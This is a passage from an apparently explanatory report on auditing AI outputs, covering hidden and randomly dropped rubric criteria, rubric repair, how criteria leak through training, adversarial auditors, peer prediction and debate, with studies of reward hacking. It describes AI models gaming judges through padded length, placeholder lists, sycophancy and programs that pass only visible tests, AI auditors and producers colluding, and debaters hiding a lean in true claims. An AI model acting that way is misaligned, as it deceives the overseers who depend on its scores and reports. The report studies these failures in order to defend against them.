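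Drawing criteria at random does help when the alternative is to mark the same few every time. In the earlier example based on Wang and Huang's model, the audit measured only whether figures had citations, so the producer neglected to make sure that the sources supported them. If the ministry tossed a coin to decide which of the two to mark, the producer would expect the same reward from each and split its effort evenly. But this only works for criteria that somebody has written down. The checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly reward the presence of things, and a random selection from them has the same bias.

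### Producers that dislike risk

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when uncertainty about the criteria improves behaviour. In its model, an employer hires a worker for two tasks and cares most about whichever gets less effort. One task takes the worker λ times as much effort as the other, and only the worker knows which. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance on each task and pays in proportion to it.

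If the employer announces equal rates for both tasks, the worker does only the easier one. The employer could pay λ times as much for the harder task, but doesn't know which task the worker finds harder. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because the contract meant for one kind of worker is even more attractive to the other kind, who can put all their effort into a task that is both easy for them and well paid. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced contracts of this sort gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

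Suppose the employer instead commits to a coin toss that decides which task earns the higher rate, and the worker has to choose before learning the result. Neglecting a task is now a gamble, and a worker who dislikes risk can reduce it by evening out the effort. In the simplest case, only the task that wins the toss earns anything. As long as the worker does some of both,

effort on the cheaper task − effort on the dearer task = ln λ ÷ (*r* × β),

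where β is the rate of pay and *r* measures the worker's aversion to risk. Suppose the dearer task costs 10% more and β is 1. A worker with an *r* of 4 splits the effort 53 to 47, and one with an *r* of 1 splits it 60 to 40. Below about 0.2, the worker does only the cheaper task, as if there had been no coin toss. This agrees with the result for risk-neutral producers.

The employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing the gamble. Ederer and colleagues show that some announced contract does better than a secret one if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker barely minds risk, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. Secrecy is more likely to do better when the worker only slightly prefers one task but strongly dislikes risk, the employer badly needs both tasks done, and measurement errors are small or closely correlated.

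The model also assumes the employer can only offer pay that rises in proportion to performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated announced contract could match the coin toss at lower cost, but they exclude such contracts because people would struggle to understand them. This reason is weaker when the "worker" is an AI model in training, since a program can apply any formula.

Training usually maximises average reward, so a trained producer is not averse to risk unless the overseer builds that in. For example, the overseer could draw one of two criteria at random, mark it from 0 to 1 and reward the square root of the mark. Balanced work would then earn more, because two marks of 0.5 would earn 0.71 on average, while marks of 0.9 and 0.1 would earn 0.63. But the overseer could give the same average reward without a draw by openly marking both criteria and averaging the square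 roots. Risk aversion is therefore a poor reason to hide criteria from a model in training, unless marking the whole list takes too much work.

### When to announce the test

When an overseer can check very little, hiding what they will check can work worse than announcing it. The economist Edward Lazear makes this argument about school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), where he compares exam questions to police on a road. Hiding the police makes drivers obey the limit everywhere if there are many of them, but if there are few, drivers will risk speeding everywhere. The city would then do better to announce where the police are, which would at least slow traffic there.

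In terms of the checklist, let *V* be the producer's cost of meeting a criterion and *K* its loss from failing one that the auditor marks. If the auditor marks *m* of *n* criteria and keeps the choice secret, the producer meets all of them when *K* × *m*/*n* exceeds *V*, and otherwise none. If the auditor announces the choice, the producer meets those *m* criteria as long as *K* exceeds *V*. Announcing is therefore better when

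*K* × *m*/*n* < *V* < *K*.

This is the deterrence condition again, with *V* as the gain from cutting a corner and *K* as everything the producer loses when caught.

Suppose there are ten criteria, *V* is 1 and *K* is 3. An auditor who can mark four should keep them secret, because the expected loss of 1.2 per criterion exceeds *V* and the producer meets all ten. If the auditor can mark only two, the expected loss falls to 0.6, and the producer meets none of the criteria if the choice is secret and two if it is announced. The auditor does better by naming a shortlist of five and marking a random two of them, because the expected loss is then 1.2 again and the producer meets all five. In a real example from Lazear, the California Highway Patrol announced before the 4 July weekend in 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, without giving exact positions.

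Lazear also concludes that students who find learning hard need to know more precisely what the test will cover, which is why young children get a list of ten spelling words and graduate students get only a subject area. The argument applies best where the penalty for each failure is fixed, as in a contract with a supplier. Many AI training methods rescale the scores of competing answers, so marking fewer criteria doesn't weaken the incentive in the same way.

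### Changing the criteria at every training step

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, tested randomly drawn criteria during model training. The researchers trained the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own checklist, averaging nearly 30 criteria. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. At every training step, the program randomly dropped roughly 30% or 50% of the criteria and computed the reward from the rest.

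The 16 answers to each question formed a group and shared the same reduced list so that training could compare them fairly.

The researchers used a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for measurement. Every 20 steps, both judges marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions, using criteria that training had not used. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers didn't use it for every answer.

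Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gauge score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising and reached 72%. A constant bias in either judge could produce a gap between the scores, but it couldn't make one fall while the other rose. The next table gives the average gauge score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

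| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. In the largest case, the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the gauge score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% of criteria dropped and 16.4 points with 50% dropped. Dropout therefore prevented at most about a quarter of the loss. All three runs peaked near step 200, with scores between 67.5% and 69.8%, and ended at about 46% without dropout and 53% with it. An overseer who monitored the gauge score and stopped training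 at its peak would have preserved far more quality than dropout did.

The medical results are also less reliable than they appear in the table. The researchers trained nearly every model only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, slightly below the model trained without dropout. Most of the medical gains are smaller than the 3.1-point difference between these two runs. The 8-billion-parameter model's science gains, 6.4 and 7.0 points at the two dropout rates, are harder to attribute to chance.

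Those gains came mainly on criteria that require analysis. Dropping half of the criteria raised the share of comparison criteria that the 8-billion-parameter model met at the end of training from 41.9% to 55.9%, and the share of limitation criteria from 52.4% to 64.8%. The share for criteria that require examples rose only 3.9 points. The model met at most 0.5% of the citation criteria with or without dropout, which is discouraging for using the method in reasoning audits.

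### Why random dropping might help

The average over random draws equals the full score, so any benefit has to come from the way a model learns. One candidate is noise. Let *f* be the chance of dropping each criterion, *w*ₖ the weight of criterion *k* and *d*ₖ the amount by which an answer's mark on that criterion exceeds its group's average. Dropping criteria multiplies the answer's average lead by 1 − *f*, which changes nothing once the training method rescales the scores. The lead also now varies from draw to draw, with variance

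*f* × (1 − *f*) × the sum of (*w*ₖ × *d*ₖ)².

The variance from dropping criteria at random grows with the square of the lead on each criterion, so a lead that depends on one criterion varies more than an equally large lead spread over many. Suppose one answer leads its group by 0.8 on a single criterion and another leads by 0.1 on each of eight. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability one half, both keep an average lead of 0.4. But the single-criterion lead is always either 0.8 or 0, so its standard deviation is 0.4, compared with only 0.14 for the spread-out lead. Noise slows learning, so the model should pick up single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements.

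The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism, and the formula describes the scores before the method rescales them. Dropout also makes a trick harder to learn in a more obvious way, since a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion gets no reward at the steps that drop that criterion. Both effects also slow the learning of honest habits that only one criterion rewards. On the ministry's checklist, only one point depends on whether the memo contradicts its sources, so dropout would make careful reading of the trial harder to learn.

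Some of the other results fit the idea that training on a fixed list leads to rote answers. Late in training without dropout, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Dropping too much also hurt. On medical questions, the 8-billion model did no worse than without dropout at rates from 20% to 50%, but slightly worse at 60%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most lowered the gauge score to 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for leaving the checklist alone. (Re-weighting criteria by later outcomes is a separate idea.)

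Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when several of them cover the same requirement. One medical question asked at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concerned how rare the injury becomes in older children, and one of these required a section headed "Upper Age Limit". If a requirement appears in three criteria and the program drops each with a 50% chance, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time.

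Block dropout raised the late gauge score by 1.5 to 2.2 points on science questions and by 0.8 to 2.8 points on medical ones, compared with ordinary dropout at the same rate. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, measured against the weaker of its two ordinary-dropout runs. In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

### Rewriting the criteria

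Dropping criteria doesn't change their wording, so a badly written criterion is just as easy to game whenever it is included in the score. Two methods from October 2026 rewrite the criteria.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair a checklist before training starts. One AI system writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A separate judge, which doesn't see the checklist, decides whether the failure is real and serious. If it is, another system revises the checklist, and the revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For the ministry's checklist, the attacking system might write a memo that cites a source for every figure but applies the results of a trial of patients over 65 to everyone. The revised checklist could then require the memo to state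 which patients each trial covered.

Yang and colleagues tested the repaired checklists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The checklists ranked 77.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for checklists that a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria hardly grew. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking system described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answer. Three small models trained on the repaired checklists had the best results on 13 of 15 measures. The evidence that this reduced gaming is indirect, because Yang and colleagues did not track a gauge during training. But the models' lead held up when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, two common ways of gaming a judge.

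The repaired checklist then stays fixed, so a model can still find weaknesses that the attacks missed. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, keep revising the checklist during training. They begin with the problem that an AI auditor may give credit for something that isn't in the answer, which hiding the criteria can't fix. They removed from each of 1,000 answers everything needed to meet a criterion that the training judge had marked as met. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

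Their method therefore gives each criterion three marks, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest. Between stages of training, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often. It also rewrites ambiguous wording, such as "considers the patient's location" when the answer is supposed to ask for the location. It uses a rewrite only if the new wording brings the marks closer to a reference panel's on answers set aside for this test, and if a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

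On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research abstracts, models trained this way were 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points more accurate than models trained by a standard method with a static judge. The 20.4-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline. Compared with the best of the other training methods, the gains were 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Each setting had only one run, so these smaller gains could easily be noise.

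Fan and Yoon also tested whether the benefit came from the final checklist itself or from revising it during training. They trained a fresh model on the final checklist without changing it further. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, accuracy rose only from 8.8% to 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full method. That is 5% of the gain, and the equivalent figure on a dental X-ray benchmark was 21%. Standard training reached 10.6% on HealthBench-Hard, so the final checklist may even have been a poor place to start. This suggests that the revisions worked because they matched the errors the model was making at the time, and that an overseer who wants the same benefit has to keep revising the checklist.

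### How criteria leak and when to retire them

A producer can work out hidden criteria from the scores it receives. Suppose it can think of 20 features that might earn points, such as a cost range or a paragraph on side effects, and that the score is a weighted sum. It submits a plain memo and then 20 variants, each with one feature added. If the marking is consistent, it can tell from the 21 scores which features count and how many points each adds.

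Training constantly repeats a rougher version of this experiment. Whenever some of the 16 answers to a question contain a feature that a hidden criterion rewards, those answers tend to score higher, and the update makes the feature more common. A criterion used as a reward therefore stays hidden only until enough updates have reinforced the features it rewards. Drawing the criteria at random makes each comparison less informative but doesn't stop this process.

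People can use past tests to predict what a new one will cover. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) examined US state tests under the No Child Left Behind law, which penalised schools for poor results. Although the questions were new each year, the mix of skills they tested stayed similar. Students did better on the skills that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them.

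The ministry can slow the leak by giving less feedback. A total reveals less than a mark for each criterion, and a bare pass or fail reveals at most one yes-or-no answer per submission. A gauge gives the producer no feedback, but a little information still leaks whenever the overseer acts on it. Choosing the best of 30 saved versions of a model by their gauge scores reveals about as much as five yes-or-no answers. One such choice does little harm, but an overseer who adjusts the training a hundred times in response to the gauge is in effect training the model on it. The chosen version's gauge score will also somewhat overstate its quality, because part of its lead is luck.

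The overseer can check whether a criterion has leaked by writing new criteria for the same aim and marking the same memos on both. If 90% of 40 memos have a source for every figure but only 70% have sources that support a randomly chosen figure, the old criterion no longer measures what the ministry wanted. A gap that large would be unusual by chance. The ministry should also replace a criterion when the producer's developer has seen it, or when its pass rate keeps rising while spot-checks find as many false claims as before.

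A requirement can still apply after its criterion is retired from the gauge. Memos should still cite their sources after every producer has learned to do it, so the ministry can move that criterion to the published checklist and add a new one to the gauge. Scores from different years then stop being comparable, though the ministry can partly fix this by also marking a batch of old memos on the new criteria. Neither of the October methods included a test of a schedule for retiring criteria, and how long a hidden criterion lasts probably depends on how often the overseer uses it as a reward.

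### Whether a hidden standard is fair

The obvious objection to undisclosed criteria is that nobody can meet a standard they aren't allowed to see. A company whose system fails the ministry's audit would not know what to fix and could not show that the auditor had made a mistake. Secrecy also lets a bad overseer reject a memo for any reason and call that reason a criterion. A producer that can't tell what the ministry wants may cover everything to protect itself, which makes its memos longer and harder to spot-check.

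The usual defence of hidden criteria is that auditors can publish the aim without publishing the test. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the examiners would choose. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made a similar case in 2004 about English hospitals, which were gaming a published list of performance indicators. According to Ederer and colleagues, Bevan and Hood compared a less predictable assessment to an exam with unseen questions, where it is safest for students to cover the syllabus.

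The ministry's syllabus could require every figure to have a source that supports it for the patients the memo is about, and require the memo to discuss any cost large enough to change the decision. A hidden criterion about the price of a full course of treatment follows from those requirements, but a producer would have good reason to complain about a hidden criterion that the memo must use the phrase "value for money", because it doesn't follow from them.

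If the overseer relies on this reply, someone outside the audit, such as an appeals panel, has to be able to see the hidden criteria and confirm that each one serves a published aim. A producer that fails should also learn which aim it missed, even if the exact test stays secret. Once the ministry retires a criterion, it can publish the criterion and the marks given under it, so that producers can check past decisions without learning anything the ministry still needs to hide.

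## Auditors rewarded for finding faults

Random draws and hidden criteria limit what the producer can learn about an audit, but they don't give the auditor a reason to open the trial report. An auditor that earns the same whatever it writes can approve the memo after a glance. The ministry could instead use an adversarial auditor, a person or AI system that earns a reward for each reported fault that deep verification confirms.

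A neutral grader also reviews the memo, but gets the same reward for a high mark as for a low one. Someone giving a second opinion decides independently whether to buy the drug, and may reach the same recommendation as the memo without noticing that the memo's cost figure is wrong. A debating opponent attacks the memo, but is rewarded when a judge takes its side, so a persuasive false objection earns as much as a true one. An adversarial auditor gets no reward for a persuasive objection if the expert then reads the trial and finds that the memo was right.

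The auditor helps because it can read all 40 claims while the expert checks only the suspicious ones. If the auditor reports five claims and both of the memo's errors are among them, the expert can find both with half a week of work. Five random checks would almost never find both.

### When to report a suspicion

Let *r* be the reward for a confirmed fault, *c* the fine for a false alarm and *q* the auditor's confidence that the expert will confirm the fault. Silence earns nothing, and a report earns on average

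*q* × *r* − (1 − *q*) × *c*.

This is positive, so the auditor should speak, when

*q* > *c* ÷ (*r* + *c*).

Suppose an AI auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that the memo's cost figure is wrong, a 30% chance that the claim about hospital stays is wrong and a 10% chance that the shelf life is wrong. If the reward equals the fine, the threshold is 50%, and the auditor reports only the cost figure. If the reward is three times the fine, the threshold falls to 25%, and the auditor also reports the claim about hospital stays. At ten times the fine, the threshold is 9%, and the auditor reports all three.

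The ministry can work out which threshold it wants. A check takes half a day, and in the earlier example a bad claim that got through wasted two and a half working weeks. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of confirming a fault is above 0.5 ÷ 12.5, or 4%. To set the threshold there, the ministry needs a reward of 24 times the fine. If the expert has time for only five checks, the ministry should raise the fine until about five reports arrive.

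Investigating a suspicion also takes work, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes in the auditor's payoff. If this work reduces the payoff by *k*, the threshold rises to (*c* + *k*) ÷ (*r* + *c*). With a reward of 10, a fine of 1 and *k* = 1, the threshold rises from 9% to 18%, so the auditor drops the shelf-life claim.

Hiring more auditors has a similar effect if they share the reward. If three auditors split a reward of 10 and each risks a fine of 1, they would each need to be 23% confident before reporting a fault. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also warns that several auditors may leave the work to one another, report the same fault twice or set off a cascade of false alarms. It suggests crediting complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, but says that identifying them may be difficult.

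### Invented faults and idle auditors

The reporting rule assumes that the expert's verdicts are right. If the expert wrongly confirms more than *c* ÷ (*r* + *c*) of invented faults, the same threshold as before, the auditor profits on average by inventing them. At the 5% rate assumed in the section on deterrence, with a reward of 24 and a fine of 1, an accusation against a true claim would earn 0.05 × 24 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.25 on average, so the auditor could profit by accusing every claim in the memo.

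The reward therefore has to stay below 19 times the fine. At ten times, an auditor who invents a fault loses 0.45 on average. The drawback is that the ministry doesn't hear about suspicions with a 4% to 9% chance of being right, some of which would have been worth checking.

An auditor can also profit from a loose definition of a fault. Suppose an auditor earns 1 for each confirmed fault and is fined 1 for each unconfirmed one. Reporting all of Fox and colleagues' suspected errors in medical notes would lose an average of 0.81 per report under their strict standard, which confirmed 9.3% of the errors, but earn 0.58 under their lenient standard, which confirmed 79.0%. The ministry should set a strict standard and pay more for faults that could change the decision, or auditors will fill their reports with trivial errors such as misprints.

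An auditor can also fail in the opposite way, by not checking. Reading a source takes effort, but the auditor is rewarded only when it finds a false claim. Suppose 5% of claims are false and a careful reading exposes 80% of those. To make reading worthwhile, the reward for each false claim found has to be worth at least 25 times the effort of one reading, before counting fines for false alarms. If the producer improves until only 1% of its claims are false, the reward has to be worth at least 125 times that effort. The auditor therefore has less reason to check whether a good producer is still good.

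The ministry can ensure there are always errors to find by planting some in the auditor's copy of the memo and rewarding it for finding those too. One planted error for every 20 claims would keep the share of false claims near 5% however good the producer became. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all altered numbers, the auditor can earn rewards by comparing numbers with sources, without testing any inferences.

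### Collusion and shared blind spots

A producer that would lose 10 if the auditor exposed a bad claim could pay up to 10 for silence. An auditor whose reward for exposing the claim is 4 would gain by accepting any bribe above 4. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcers enough to make such bribes pointless, which here means a reward of at least 10.

AI systems can collude without a bribe. If a developer trains a producer and an auditor together and rewards both whenever a memo passes, they will learn to get memos passed. A developer could also get a lenient audit by trying out ten honest auditors and keeping the one that reports the fewest faults, even though none of them agreed to be lenient.

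An auditor can't report an error it doesn't notice, however much it is paid. If it learned from the same data as the producer, it may believe the same false claim. The expert may believe the claim too, and then an auditor that correctly reports the error is fined. The ministry should therefore let the auditor contest a verdict with new evidence. Challenges of this kind made Huang and colleagues' specialists much more accurate.

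### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about auditors' incentives comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator at 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

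Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements to check their accuracy. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of ordinary plants as within the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures low enough to pass and high enough to be believable.

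For a randomly chosen half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

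Across all pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the scheme can't have improved reporting just by attracting firms that were already more honest.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the fact that the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings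 lowers it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants, relative to the others, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay mattered, but its timing was not random. The auditors were also not fully adversarial, since they earned money for accuracy and not for each violation they found.

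The design's most useful feature for the ministry may be that the back-checks covered readings the auditors had passed as well as those they had reported as violations. If the expert checks only reported faults, an auditor that reports none can never be found wrong. The ministry should also choose the auditor and pay it from its own budget, so that the producer's developer has no say in either.

### Paying auditors to agree

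Back-checks are expensive, so an overseer might prefer to hire several auditors and pay each one for agreeing with the others. Such schemes, called peer prediction, assume that an auditor who expects the others to read carefully can best match them by reading carefully too.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* how this can fail when auditors also notice something easier to judge than quality. In their main example, students grade one another's essays and can see the length, formatting and grammar at a glance.

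Suppose two auditors mark claims as sound or unsound, half of the claims are unsound, and each auditor earns 10 when their verdicts match. A careful reading costs 1 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Two careful auditors agree on 82% of claims (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong), so each earns an average of 7.2 per claim after costs. If both instead pass claims with long footnotes and fail the rest, they always agree and earn 10, even though footnote length is unrelated to soundness. If only one of them switched to careful reading, they would agree half the time and the careful auditor would earn 4.

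Gao and colleagues prove that adjusting the payments cannot remove this problem in general. Their theorem covers any scheme that bases payment only on the auditors' reports and requires no advance knowledge of how their evidence is distributed. For every such scheme, there are situations in which all the auditors are worse off doing honest, careful work than following a worthless cue. If checking footnote length and judging soundness produce the same pattern of reports, auditors earn the same for either, but only judging soundness takes effort.

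The remedy is to compare some verdicts with an expert's. On the remaining claims, auditors could still be paid for agreeing with each other, or they could be paid a flat amount. Gao and colleagues find that the flat payment can need fewer checks. In the example, suppose the expert is always right and matching the expert also earns 10. On a checked claim, a careful auditor earns 9 on average and one who relies on footnotes earns 5. Careful reading costs 1, so with the flat payment it is worthwhile once the expert checks a quarter of the claims, whatever the other auditor does.

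If auditors are still paid for agreeing on unchecked claims, the expert has to check about 48% of claims before both auditors are better off reading carefully than relying on footnotes. The checks have to outweigh the rewards of following the group as well as the effort of reading. Gao and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, flat payment needs no more checks than any general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of. Two of them had also helped run a flat-payment system in a large class for three years and found that it worked.

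Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute Gao and colleagues' conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. Gao and colleagues let an auditor choose only between full effort and none, and they count checks but not the money paid to auditors. Xu and colleagues allow any level of effort, pay people by rank and look for the smallest total payment that sustains a given effort. They rate each scheme by its spot-check equivalent, the share of tasks an overseer would have to check against the truth to motivate people equally well.

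In their main simulation, 50 workers answered 500 multiple-choice questions, with five workers on each question. At a moderate level of effort, simply paying workers for agreeing with each other worked better than checking 60% of the answers against the truth. Several more elaborate schemes worked nearly as well as checking 50%. Spot-checks do worse in this setting partly because payments can't go below zero, which rules out the heavy fines that would make rare checks effective.

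But the simulation leaves out the danger that worried Gao and colleagues. Its workers report whatever they observe, and those who make no effort guess at random, so idle workers have no shared surface feature, such as footnotes, to agree on. Xu and colleagues make a good case that agreement can keep a diligent group diligent, but they do not show that it can correct a group that has settled on a shortcut. Gao and colleagues' warning is more relevant to AI auditors built on similar models, which may well notice the same surface features without communicating. The ministry could use disagreement to decide where to send its expert, but it should base the auditors' rewards on what the expert finds.

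### Training a producer against an auditor

When the auditor is an AI system, the overseer can train it alongside the producer. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* points out that fixed rewards recreate the inspection game. At the only point where neither side would gain by changing its behavior, the producer's fault rate equals the auditor's reporting threshold. With a reward of 10, a fine of 1 and no penalty for investigating, 9% of the answers would be faulty. Training generally doesn't settle there, so the paper proposes changing the rewards as the two systems adapt.

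Its experiment used two copies of a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The producer either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor could then write one test that it expected the program to fail, or stay silent. Reference tests determined whether the program was correct, so deep verification took almost no time. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well each had served the designers' aims. A correct program without a false alarm scored 1, a caught error 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

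On problems kept out of training, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses. Three other methods ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. Two of these also trained the producer against an auditor, but with fixed rewards, so adding an auditor was not enough by itself.

Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the method produced wrong programs on 56.75% of tasks, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. The programs it wrote were more often correct than those of any other system tested. But it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks overall than the fixed-reward version, and by the designers' own scoring it did worse than the untrained model. Each method was also trained only once. The result is encouraging for tasks with reliable tests that are easy to run, but a health ministry has no such tests for its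 memos.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor against an opponent called the Hacker. The Hacker learns to write answers that a fixed scoring model overrates and that the auditor fails to recognise as gamed. The auditor is a small classifier that reads the scoring model's internal activity. It learns from examples that the researchers' program labels as genuine or gamed, rather than from rewards for confirmed faults. The researchers then freeze the auditor and use it to train an ordinary model, cutting the reward for any answer that looks gamed.

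The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the middle of three models by release date. A sycophantic answer gives up a correct position because the user disagrees, and a gamed program passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Measure | Before reward training | Ordinary training | Training with the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
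| Gamed programs | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The auditor prevented most of the gaming. Helpfulness stayed almost the same as under ordinary training (78.6 against 79.2), and the share of coding problems solved rose slightly. Retraining the scoring model on the Hacker's answers, without the auditor, left 43.1% of answers sycophantic and 32.3% of programs gamed. A method that looked for answers on which several scoring models disagreed did worse still. According to Beigi and colleagues, it did poorly because scoring models trained on the same data tend to overrate the same answers.

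The auditor wrongly flagged 4.4–6.8% of genuine answers and missed 5.2–8.6% of gamed ones. Even at these rates, a large share of alarms are false when gaming is rare. If 5% of answers were gamed, the rates for programs (5.6% and 5.2%) would make more than half of all alarms false. This is tolerable if an alarm only prompts an expert to check the answer, but not if it automatically penalises the producer.

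An auditor trained on one kind of gaming did not always recognise another. Training on sycophancy helped it recognise excessive length, and vice versa, but transfer to or from gamed programs was only slightly better than chance. The method also needs access to the scoring model's internal activity, which a ministry buying advice from an outside company would probably not have. Nor can it correct mistakes in the human preferences that the scoring model learned from.

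### When every claim is true but the memo leans

An auditor paid for finding false claims earns nothing from a memo that misleads with true ones. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this problem in a formal model of debate in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. One AI system, the debater, argues that a long computation gives the answer yes. At each step it states the probability that the next result is a 1, and a second system can challenge that probability. A challenge ends the debate, and a verifier with little time tests only the disputed step.

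The debater can push each figure slightly in one direction to hint at something outside the question. A debater correctly arguing that a bridge is unsafe, for example, might choose evidence that points to neglected maintenance. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts hardly affect the debater's chance of winning, while the information in them adds up over many steps. They measure how much information the transcript carries, not whether a reader would draw a false conclusion from it.

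Their remedy lets the opponent challenge the average shift over the last *W* steps. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but a constant bias does not, so the smallest bias this audit is sure to catch is proportional to 1/√*W*. When the correct answer is yes, an unbiased debater wins at least 60% of the time, and one with a persistent bias above that threshold wins at most once in 150.

The proof depends on three assumptions. Small errors in individual steps must have a limited effect on the final answer. The opponent must be honest and test the figures thoroughly. The verifier must be able to draw many independent samples of whatever the computation consults, which may be human judgement.

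That last assumption is very demanding. The window has to cover at least 256 steps to catch every lean that the first theorem shows does not hurt the debater's chances. Even for a computation that is not very sensitive to errors, the formulas in the proof then call for more than ten billion samples, and no ministry could ask people that many questions. Holland and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer samples.

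Auditing a pattern can still work on a small scale. Suppose the memo had to make 12 choices between two equally defensible figures, such as a high and a low estimate of demand, and 11 of the choices favoured buying the drug. If the producer had no lean, at least 11 would favour buying only about 0.3% of the time. The auditor could report the pattern as a single fault, and the expert could check it by reworking the memo with the other figures and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The ministry would have to list the 12 choices before the auditor saw which way they went, because an auditor paid for finding a lean could otherwise make one appear by picking its examples.

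## What later outcomes reveal about earlier reasoning

Spot-checks, hidden criteria and adversarial auditors all miss a false belief that the producer, the auditor and the ministry's expert share. The memo's forecast is a 30% chance that demand will exceed ordinary supply by the end of 2027, and the outcome will give the ministry a test that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Outcome grounding means using resolved outcomes like this to judge or correct process scores.

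The ministry can use deep verification to check whether the evidence supported a claim, but an outcome only shows what happened. Anyone who reads the trial can establish which patients had shorter hospital stays, and nothing that happens in 2027 will change that. When 2027 ends, everyone will know whether the shortage came, but not whether 30% was a sensible figure.

### Why one result says so little

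Good reasoning can end badly, and poor reasoning can end well:

| | The epidemic comes | The epidemic does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Sound memo | The ministry buys the drug for good reasons and needs it | The ministry buys the drug for good reasons and it expires unused |
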